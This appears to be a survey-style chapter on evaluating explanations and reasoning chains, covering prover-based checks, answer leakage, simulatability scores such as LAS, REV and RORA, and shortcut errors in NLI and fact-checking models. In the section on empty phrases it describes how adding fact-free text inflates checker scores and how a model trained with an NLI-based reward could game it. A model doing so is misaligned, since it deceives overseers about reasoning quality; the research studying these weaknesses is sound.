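Bad explanations can also pass when their axioms contradict each other, because a contradiction entails everything. Quan and colleagues check for this by having the prover try to derive a statement that is false by definition. If it succeeds, the axioms are inconsistent. Ansari and Liza check that the cited premises can all be true at once before they accept a step. They also inspected the translations of 50 steps that had passed and judged 46 accurate. Of the other four, three made a stronger claim than the person had, and one changed the meaning.

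How often translation fails depends heavily on the language. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked 10,830 chains of thought from ten models, with GPT-4o as translator and a prover called Vampire. They first tested whether the translated premises led to the known answer. On two datasets with simple, formulaic sentences, this worked more than 99% of the time. On FOLIO, whose sentences people wrote in ordinary English, it worked 71% of the time. About 88% of the individual premises in FOLIO had a translation equivalent to the dataset's own formula. If errors are independent, a problem with five premises would have all five right only about 54% of the time. (Some of the supposed errors may be mistakes in the dataset's formulas, given how many of those Ansari and Liza had to exclude.)

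If the prover's verdict contradicts the known answer, Zheng and colleagues' system translates the problem again, up to three attempts. This is reasonable for studying how models reason on a benchmark, but it isn't possible for a new question, because the answer is what someone is trying to check. The method could also accept a faulty translation that happens to produce the right answer.

### Whose explanation is it after the repair?

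The repaired explanation of the photo album is a valid argument, but the original author wrote none of its three sentences. That author was a person, since Quan and colleagues repaired human explanations from existing datasets. The same loop could repair a model's explanation, and then it would matter a great deal whether the score was for the original or the repaired version. Suppose a model explains "mammal" with the remark about ships. The loop could delete the remark, since no proof would use it, and replace it with explanation (a). If a grader then scored the repaired version, the model would get credit for an explanation it didn't write.

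Most of the repaired explanations were good. Human evaluators found no false statements in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations for e-SNLI or WorldTree. They found errors in about 2% of the QASC explanations, or roughly one per model. One false statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which isn't true of snakes. A few repairs, mainly in WorldTree, only restated the premise and hypothesis. But for the science questions, Quan and colleagues gave the system only correct answers, so their results don't show how often it would also produce a valid argument for a wrong answer, such as that a dolphin is a fish.

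For this reason, Ansari and Liza chose not to make any repairs. They instructed o3-mini to translate each step exactly as written, so that a wrong claim would stay wrong in the formula. If the translator had corrected mistakes, the solver would have accepted steps that were wrong as written.

VeriCoT's first pass is a compromise between the two approaches. It leaves the chain as it is and lists the added premises separately, so a reader can see that (b) depends on a rule about milk and decide whether the omission matters. Feng and colleagues also tried a second stage, in which the model received the results of the check and revised its chain. The share of passing chains rose from 45% to 60% on the logic problems, from 25% to 33% on the biomedical questions and from 15% to 25% on tax law. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on the logic problems and rising by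 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax law.

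## Explanations that pass by repeating the answer

Every statement entails itself, so the circular dolphin explanation (c), "A dolphin is clearly a mammal, as any biologist will confirm," passes an entailment test. It may well score higher than the complete explanation (a), because its wording is close to the hypothesis. Raising the threshold would then reject good explanations before circular ones.

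In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested measures of how consistent an explanation is with a model's answer. They reasoned that nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a good measure should give its highest score to an "explanation" that contains only the answer. This requirement makes sense for consistency, but a measure that meets it will score the single word "mammal" higher than explanation (a).

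### Stating, paraphrasing and hinting

Label leakage means that an explanation gives away the answer without giving a reason for it. An explanation can do this openly ("A dolphin is clearly a mammal"), by paraphrase ("Dolphins belong to the class Mammalia") or by a hint ("Don't be fooled by the fins"). An NLI model should label the first two as entailment and the hint as neutral. But a model choosing between "fish" and "mammal" can easily guess the answer from the hint, so hints are a bigger problem for tests based on prediction than for NLI tests.

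Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how often human explanations give away the answer (*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, 2022). They sorted 1,221 explanations from CoS-E, the common-sense dataset that Narang and colleagues' raters scored so poorly.

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| Does not give it away | 4.8% | 43.7% |

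One question asks where to find a cheap book, and the explanation for the answer "discount store" is "discount shop retail shop". Another asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country one can get a great cup of coffee, and the explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. The researchers counted this as background knowledge, but coffee production isn't really why Mexico is the answer. Mexico is the only country among the options, which also include a diner and a kitchen.

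An explanation can give away the answer and still be useful. Raters also judged 120 explanations from ECQA, a more carefully written set for the same questions. Of these, 83.3% gave away the answer and 85.8% added background knowledge, so at least 69% did both. A subtler problem is that ECQA's explanations always discuss the correct option first, so a model can learn to pick whichever option comes first without using the reasons. Shuffling the sentences removes this clue.

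### Masking the answer

The obvious remedy is to hide the answer. *Believing without Seeing*, which studies explanations of answers about images, uses a four-step method:

1. **Mask.** GPT-4o replaces every mention of any answer option in the explanation with a blank.
2. **Convert.** A language model turns the question and each option into a statement.
3. **Score.** The verifier that Sanyal and colleagues trained gives the probability that the masked explanation entails each statement.
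4. **Compare.** The chosen answer's probability, divided by the total for all the options, is the explanation's *Contrastiveness*.

In one example, a model said that a photo was taken at noon because there was a clock on the building and the sun was at its highest. The correct answer was afternoon. The masked explanation scored 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, and the fourth option, dawn, evidently added almost nothing to the total. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57.

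Masking works on explanation (c), because "A dolphin is clearly a ___, as any biologist will confirm" supports "fish" as well as it supports "mammal". Paraphrases are harder to catch. In one example, a model described a surface as "empty" and explained that there were no other objects on it. A version of the test that masks only the chosen answer, and doesn't compare it with the others, scored this explanation 0.964. Its contrastiveness score was only 0.393, but probably because two of the other options, "barren" and "minimalist", mean much the same as "empty". With more distinct options, the paraphrase could have passed.

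An explanation can also score highly by using words associated with the answer. One model's answer was that a bottle contained spices, and its explanation was that the person holding the bottle was probably seasoning food to add flavour and aroma. The simpler test gave this a score of 0.999, although the explanation never describes the bottle, which held bacon bits.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that even when "not" is blanked out, a model can often infer it from the grammar around it. In "Dolphins do ___ have gills," for instance, the missing word is almost certainly "not". Their pilot experiments showed that models use such clues.

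Masking can also damage good explanations. Explanation (a) becomes "Animals that feed their young milk are ___. Dolphins feed their young milk." The masked version no longer contains the general rule, so it is no better than explanation (b) and passes only if the NLI model supplies the rule.

The researchers combined Contrastiveness with a second score, Visual Fidelity, which turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions and gives the share that another model answers with "yes". They measured how much higher each score was, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones. Across three models and three datasets, the difference was 0.119 for Contrastiveness, 0.106 for Visual Fidelity and 0.161 for their product. The two scores are therefore more useful together, but these figures don't show how many circular explanations masking catches.

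The same study also asked GPT-4o to list anything the explanation adds to the answer. An explanation passed if the list wasn't empty. This test is too easy to pass, and the average score was only 0.004 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Another approach tests *simulatability*, which is whether an explanation helps an observer, called the simulator, predict the model's answer. The simulator was originally a person, but researchers now often use a second language model. An explanation can also help the simulator just by restating the answer, so Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction, LAS, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020).

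Their simulator, a T5 model, predicts each answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as "leaking". Let *c*(…) be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer from the text in brackets and 0 if it doesn't. Then

LAS₀ = average of *c*(question, explanation) − *c*(question), over the non-leaking explanations

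LAS₁ = the same average, over the leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

| Group | Explanations | Correct with explanation | Correct from question alone | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 48 | 0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 12 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0.30 |

The plain gain is 0.30, but LAS is (0.40 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. Most of the apparent benefit came from explanations that revealed the answer, and the others slightly lowered the simulator's accuracy.

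The correction can reverse a ranking. Hase and colleagues tested a system that answered common-sense questions and then explained its answers. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the system's answers when given its explanations, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. But the system's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

LAS separates leaking explanations from the rest, but leakage still affects the scores within the leaking group. If the simulator can't answer from the question alone, an explanation that only restates the answer gets the maximum gain of 1. Each group's average can also rest on very few cases. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3% determine half of the score. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined.

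LAS is also hard to check against human opinion. Three of the researchers played the simulator on 600 examples, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the model's. Online workers' ratings of the explanations showed no relationship to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People may like circular explanations, but good explanations often contain their conclusions too.

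### When the simulator ignores the explanation

An explanation is of little use to a simulator that can already predict the answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of a text classifier's labels, with explanations, and had them predict its labels for new texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the new texts, so a simulator that always chose the correct label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the names of the labels scored above 0.7, so they evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

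Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In a task about people's professions, one method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712.

Poché and colleagues hid the label names behind codes such as "Class_0", which should force the simulator to use the explanations. An explanation that only matched each code to its real name, for instance "Class_0" to "surgeon", beat every other method of the same type, though it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Banning the names wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms could reveal them too. These experiments used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning step, and larger models may use explanations better.

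A large gain in prediction accuracy can be equally misleading. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models to answer questions with and without human explanations in the input. The explanations raised accuracy from 69.5% to 87.8% on an earlier version of CoS-E and from 57.2% to 98.9% on ECQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that even explanations that people consider poor can be helpful. Such explanations can help a model find the answer, but so would "discount shop retail shop". On ECQA, a model could get most of the way to 98.9% by picking the option that the explanation discusses first.

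### REV: measuring what the explanation adds

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) compare an explanation with what they call a vacuous rationale, which only combines the question and answer into a sentence. An explanation should add something to that sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

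The underlying quantity is *conditional usable information*:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

*Y* is the answer, *B* the restatement and *R* the explanation. H(Y | B) is the lowest average value of −log P(answer) that a given type of model can achieve when it predicts the answer from *B*, and it is higher when the model is less certain. The difference is how much the explanation reduces the model's uncertainty beyond what the restatement does. The information is called "usable" because it depends on what that type of model can extract. For example, an explanation in an unbreakable code may contain a lot of information that the model can't use.

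For a single explanation, the score is

REV = log *g*(answer | explanation, restatement) − log *g′*(answer | restatement)

where *g* and *g′* are the probabilities from two models trained on human explanations and on restatements. (The information gain that Prasad and colleagues calculate for each step of a chain is a related idea.) Suppose that *g′* gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60 from the restatement. The other probabilities below are also invented, and the logarithms are natural.

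| Explanation | Probability of "refrigerator" | REV |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold slows decay, and refrigerators are cold." | 0.90 | log(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41 |
| "You can keep mushrooms fresh in a refrigerator." | 0.60 | log(0.60 / 0.60) = 0 |
| "Mushrooms grow best in a damp forest." | 0.15 | log(0.15 / 0.60) = −1.39 |

Although the restatement contains the answer, *g′* is very uncertain because its input doesn't include the question, so the answer could be "refrigerator" or "mushrooms". If *g′* gave the answer a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation could score only 0.01. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection, and they found a related flaw. An "explanation" that just repeats the question scores 0.436, presumably because it reveals which word is the answer, while human explanations from ECQA averaged only 0.284 in their tests.

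Chen, Brahman and colleagues compared REV with human ratings on 230 ECQA questions. Each question had one human explanation and one from each of three T5 models. The first model saw the correct answer, the second answered before explaining, and the third explained before answering. People rated the human explanations highest, followed by those from the first, second and third models. REV ranked the four groups the same way, while LAS reversed the last two. But matching a ranking of four groups is weak evidence that a score works for individual explanations. When Jiang and colleagues compared REV with ratings of individual explanations on another dataset, the correlation was 0.05.

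Some of REV's own examples are also doubtful. "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" is little more than a restatement, but it scored 0.34 as an explanation of where people keep old pictures. For a question about where to park near a house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, close to the human explanation's 0.48. REV does not measure whether an explanation is true, and it can reward an explanation of a wrong answer.

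### RORA: training a model to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues' own method, RORA, tries to measure what an explanation contributes after discounting whatever gives away the answer. It has three stages:

1. **Find the leak.** Train a very simple model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. Such a model can't follow an argument, so it relies on giveaway words. Flag the words that influence its guesses most across the whole dataset.
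2. **Rewrite it.** Have a language model fill in the flagged words again, once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" then appears in one version and "The answer is False" in another, while the correct label stays the same.
3. **Train the evaluator.** Train a model to predict the label equally well from all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. It learns that "The answer is True" tells it nothing.

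The score is the average of

log P(answer | question, explanation) − log P(answer | question)

where the first probability comes from the trained evaluator and the second from a model that sees only the question.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues altered human explanations. One explanation of why Chuck Norris could ride a horse is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The second column of scores below is for explanations like this with a sentence added that states the answer. The last two columns are for text that contains no reasons. A good measure should score the first two columns about equally and the last two near zero. StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions. "Plain gain" is the improvement in accuracy without correction for leakage.

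| Dataset and measure | Human explanation | The same, plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, plain gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
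| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| ECQA, plain gain | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |

LAS wrongly scores restatements above human explanations on both datasets. REV ranks them correctly on ECQA but not on StrategyQA, where adding "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" raises its score sharply. RORA is the only measure that ranks them correctly on both.

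RORA doesn't remove leakage completely. On StrategyQA, restatements still score over a third as much as the human explanations, although a stronger evaluator reduced this to about 7%. On ECQA's questions, the CoS-E explanations score only 0.398, compared with 0.325 for restatements, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that many of those explanations add nothing.

RORA's correlation with individual human ratings was 0.36, much better than REV's 0.05 but modest. The method also requires training several models on a large set of similar explanations, so it is far less convenient than an NLI model for checking a single explanation. If the penalty in the third stage is too strong, the evaluator learns to ignore the reasons as well, and all the scores fall towards zero.

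### When entailment and information disagree

An entailment score depends on whether the answer follows from the explanation, while an information score (LAS, REV or RORA) depends on how much the explanation helps a particular model find the answer. The information scores therefore don't replace the entailment test. Comparing the two kinds of score can reveal problems that neither shows alone, but most combinations of scores have more than one possible cause.

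| Entailment score | Information score | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A complete argument that tells the evaluator something new, such as (a); or a restatement that the correction for leakage missed |
| High | Near zero | A restatement, such as (c); or a good argument for an answer the evaluator already knew |
| Low | High | Real but inconclusive evidence, such as dolphins coming up to breathe; an unstated premise, as in (b); or a mere hint |
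| Low | Near zero | An irrelevant remark, such as the one about ships |
| Low | Negative | An explanation that points to a different answer |

The second row includes the problem of old evidence, in which (a) may score no better than (c) if the evaluator already knows that dolphins are mammals. Deleting the sentences that state the answer and testing whether the rest entails it would distinguish the two. Explanation (a) would pass this test even if it had ended with "So a dolphin is a mammal," while (c) would have no text left to test.

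But this requires a way to recognise restatements. Testing whether a sentence and the answer entail each other can also remove a good reason. Given ordinary background knowledge, "Dolphins feed their young milk" entails the answer and is entailed by it, because all mammals feed their young milk and, under the rule behind (a), only mammals count as doing so.

As a simpler safeguard, Poché and colleagues recommend including in every comparison an explanation that only names the answer. If that explanation scores highest, the measure is rewarding leakage.

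## Errors made by the models that judge entailment

A restatement such as explanation (c) passes an entailment test even when the NLI model labels it correctly. But NLI models may also label a hypothesis as entailed when the explanation doesn't support it, or as not entailed when it does. Some of these errors are systematic, and researchers first documented them in classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

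### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

An NLI label describes how two texts are related, so a model shouldn't be able to work it out from only one of them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses from each of two corpora, SNLI and MultiNLI, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

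The clues came from how online workers had written the hypotheses. One SNLI caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The workers wrote hypotheses to this effect:

- *Entailment*: the dock has at least three people on it.
- *Neutral*: the woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- *Contradiction*: she is not accepting payment for the sticks.

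Writers can quickly produce a true sentence by making the caption vaguer, so "animal", "outdoors" and "at least" became signs of entailment. They can add a purpose or a cause to produce a sentence that might be true, or add "no" or "nobody" to produce a false one. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Full NLI models benefit from the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% of those it got wrong.

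Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them. One of the six was SciTail, where the hypotheses are statements made from science questions and their answers, much like "A dolphin is a mammal." The model scored 66.6% there, compared with 60.0% for the most common label, a much smaller advantage than the 35 points it had on SNLI.

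This shortcut would make an explanation's score depend on how the answer is worded. "A dolphin is a mammal" is short and general, like many entailed hypotheses in SNLI, so even the remark about ships could score too high as an explanation of it. "A dolphin is not a fish" contains a negative word, so a good explanation of it could score too low. Yes-or-no questions are especially prone to this problem, because the answer "no" usually becomes a negative statement.

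Researchers are still trying to stop models from judging entailment by clues in the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) first trains a hypothesis-only model, then uses its predictions to train the main model to rely less on those clues.

### Relying on shared words

The second shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates, to detect this shortcut. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half follow from it. The table gives results for BERT, the strongest of the four models tested, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI.

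| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Example that does not follow | Correct when it follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

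Guessing would score 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs, and online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they were evidently not using BERT's shortcut.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from using the shared-words rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and only 261 that broke it. About half of those 261 have a negative word in the premise but not in the hypothesis (such as "I don't care" paired with "I care"), so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

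Adding 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%, but the improvement didn't always extend to new sentence types. In one experiment, every passive sentence in the added pairs had a hypothesis that didn't follow from it. BERT then misjudged every passive sentence whose hypothesis did follow.

Small classifiers still often mistake shared words for entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs that share words without entailment. The study's method raised the HANS score to 54.3%, little better than guessing. The fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment.

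Explanations normally share words with their answers, so the shortcut could easily affect their scores. Here are three invented premises for the hypothesis "Dolphins are fish."

| Premise | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Sailors once believed that dolphins are fish." | neutral |
| "All fish can swim. Dolphins can swim." | neutral |
| "All animals that can swim are fish. Dolphins can swim." | entailment |

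The first premise contains the hypothesis word for word. An explanation that mentions a wrong answer in order to reject it could therefore score highly as support for that answer. The second and third premises use nearly the same words, but only the third is a valid argument, and a model that mainly counts shared words can't distinguish them.

The shortcut can also lower the scores of good explanations. "Dolphins feed their young milk" never uses the word "mammal", so it could score too low even if the model has learned the rule linking milk to mammals. Large language models may have a similar weakness. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), prompted models tended to do worse at inference when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so the lack of shared wording may not be the only cause.

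### Negation, numbers, length and specialist subjects

Most of the recent measurements of these errors come from fact-checking, where the premise is a source document and the hypothesis is a claim about it. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. They had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing the meaning. One summary said that an author had mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. The new version said that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. Rewordings like this often lowered the scores from two of the measures, UniEval and MiniCheck (a model trained to check claims against documents). Explanations that work by elimination, such as "A dolphin is not a fish because it has no gills," could get wrongly low scores in the same way.

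Numbers are difficult to judge because a correct claim need not repeat the source's figure exactly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that has "1000.3" where the claim has "1000". Whether the document supports the claim depends on how much precision the context requires.

A simple rule for comparing numbers doesn't solve this. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a fact-checking system that combines the verdicts of three models and that their company sells. One of its rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. They tested the system on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The rule decided 136 claims, wrongly rejecting 107 that the source supported and correctly rejecting 29 that it didn't. Supported claims are much more common in the collection, so each figure is about 0.5%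 of its class, and the rule's gains and losses roughly cancel out when the two classes count equally.

Long documents also cause errors. One of the system's three models, which reads each document and claim as a whole, had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for documents under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The length groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not account for the entire drop. Among summaries of full-length news articles, the same model detected only 21 of the 57 that were unsupported, while the full system, which checks a claim part by part, detected 33. Most explanations are much shorter than a news article, but a premise that also includes a source text can be just as long.

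In specialist subjects, the main error seems to be rejecting claims that are supported. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck on two sets of financial claims, and its recall, the share of supported claims it accepted, was 45.6% and 38.6%. The published figures imply that it wrongly accepted 7% to 10% of the unsupported claims. Extra training on financial text raised recall to 58.4% and 47.4%. A low score from a checker without training in the subject is therefore weak evidence that a specialist explanation is bad.

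### Raising a score with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also tried to raise the scores of summaries without improving them, by adding text that contributes no facts. One addition was "the document discusses", a sentence fragment they chose after looking for word pairs that were common in the highest-scoring summaries. The other was a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

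Adding either phrase to the end of a summary raised its scores on four of the measures by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a factual error did. One of the four was based on NLI, and the others were specialised models, including MiniCheck. In an example chosen for its large effect, the MiniCheck score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to score the summaries directly, hardly changed.

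This result doesn't transfer directly to the usual test of an explanation. The summary is the hypothesis, and the phrases make it look more like something a document would entail. An explanation is instead the premise, and its author can't change the hypothesis. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test phrases added to the premise. A simple test would be to add "This explanation entails the answer" to the remark about ships. If the score rises, phrases added to the premise can also game the NLI model.

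The result does transfer when the steps of an explanation are the hypotheses. *RSAT* (2026) trains small language models to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells that each reasoning step uses. Part of the reward is

R = (1/K) × the sum of P(entailment) over all K steps

where the cited cells are the premise, the step is the hypothesis, and a small NLI classifier supplies the probability. A language model that found a phrase this classifier favours could earn more reward without reasoning any better. Other parts of the reward, such as the one for a correct answer, wouldn't prevent this, because an empty phrase in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged.

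### Checking facts and checking logic

A model can be good at comparing a step with a source but bad at judging whether the step follows from earlier ones. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark that separates these tasks. It contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 chains of thought generated by three language models. Annotators marked whether each step introduces a fact, draws an inference or does both. They compared the facts with Wikipedia paragraphs and judged the inferences assuming the stated facts were true.

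In one example, the premises of a reasoning chain are that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and the conclusion is that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the premises, so the chain counts as logically correct.

The table shows how well several models reproduced the annotators' labels. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Step against source | Step against earlier steps |
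|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier trained on NLI data (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B, prompted | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The NLI classifier was the best at checking facts and the worst at checking logic. On logic, it scored only slightly higher than tossing a coin, which would score about 45 because about 80% of the inferences were correct. It tended to reject correct inferences, while the prompted models tended to accept incorrect ones. Deciding whether an explanation supports an answer is closer to checking logic, because the judge must accept the premises as given and follow the argument. A model's success at comparing claims with documents therefore doesn't show that it can test explanations.

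Prompting a model to judge a whole chain at once also worked badly. Combining the model's separate verdicts on the steps raised macro-F1 for whole chains from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM-2-L and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3.

Newer scores on REVEAL cover mainly the first task. Hobbs and Hinson report that in November 2026, the six published systems with the highest LLM-AggreFact averages had balanced accuracies of 88.6% to 91.6% on its REVEAL claims. These accuracies can't be compared directly with the macro-F1 scores, and they don't measure how well the systems judge logic. Prompted models may still accept too much bad reasoning, as the open models did when they judged segments directly in Kohli and colleagues' clinical experiment.

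*GRACE* (2026) points out that a step REVEAL labels "unsupported" may be true but matched with the wrong Wikipedia paragraph, because the language models wrote their chains from memory and a search program found the paragraphs afterwards. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps themselves and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed extra knowledge or reasoning to connect it to the step. GRACE's benchmark gives language models the source text before they write and sorts their errors into eight types, including reversed logic.

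### Small classifiers, specialised checkers and large models

Seo and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with 12 general language models on claims from 14 datasets. OpenAI's o1 did best when its prompt included nine worked examples. The table also includes ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter checker that the researchers trained on artificial claims requiring facts from several documents. The scores are macro-F1.

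| Claims | o1 with examples | MiniCheck | ClearCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (11 datasets) | 85.4 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| Hover (several facts to combine) | 85.3 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| CoverBench (complex claims, some about tables) | 75.1 | 59.3 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck was within four points of o1 on the first two rows but 10 to 16 points behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Explanations often require such reasoning too, since even the dolphin argument combines a rule with a fact. ClearCheck's results suggest that some of the gap is due to training data rather than model size.

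Seo and colleagues' comparison of nine models may slightly favour large ones. They corrected or removed about 16% of the claims because the labels were wrong or debatable, and MiniCheck fell from second to fifth. They looked for bad labels only where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the dataset. This would find labels that unfairly counted against language models, but could miss ones that counted only against MiniCheck. However, people checked the changes, and the ranking excluded the four models used in the search.

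By late 2026, specialised checkers had caught up on LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson report that "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text, held the top five places among published systems. The best had 27 billion parameters and averaged 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson also tested their system and its three component models on the same 2,992 claims to compare the kinds of error they made.

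| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The averages are close, but the decision models accepted about a third of the unsupported claims, compared with about a fifth for the frontier model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also found that a decision model and a frontier model had similar overall scores but made different errors. The frontier model is the better choice here for filtering out bad explanations, while a decision model is better for avoiding the rejection of good ones. Hobbs and Hinson used only one prompt per model, and a different prompt could change the balance between these two kinds of error.

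Compute and price may decide which model to use for judging entailment. The NLI classifier in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters, needs less than 1 GB of memory and reads each pair once, so it is practical for jobs that need many labels, such as Kohli and colleagues' audit or scoring every response during training. Hobbs and Hinson cite another team's panel of ten small open models, which scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at about 1/64 of the price.

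A mixed system can save money by using an expensive frontier model only for hard cases. Hobbs and Hinson's system skipped the frontier model when its two decision models both confidently accepted a claim. These acceptances were correct 98.7% of the time, but they covered only 20% of the claims.

### Answering from memory

A large model may also judge the hypothesis by what it learned in training and ignore the premise. It could then accept the remark about ships because dolphins are mammals, and reject the valid but false explanation (d) because dolphins aren't fish.

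Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on ordinary Wikipedia articles and on versions altered to consistently state something false. For each article, the model scored one summary that matched it and one that didn't. It gave the mismatched summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with the ordinary articles, and in 3.1% with the altered articles, where the mismatched summary was true in the real world.

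That is still a low rate, but the test was easier than judging many explanations. The false claim appeared explicitly in the altered articles, and the model only had to score the matching summary higher. The remark about ships, by contrast, neither supports nor contradicts the claim that dolphins are mammals, so the model's outside knowledge can more easily determine the label. Newer models may behave differently. To address the problem, *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) fine-tunes language models so that their verdicts depend on the evidence they receive.

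One check is to score the answer with an unrelated explanation. If "A dolphin is a mammal" still gets a high score, the score comes from the model's memory or from the wording of the hypothesis. Another check is to replace the key word with an invented one. "Animals that feed their young milk are wugs. Dolphins feed their young milk" entails that a dolphin is a wug, which no model could have memorized. The second check can't be used for (b), because without the stated rule nothing connects milk to being a wug.

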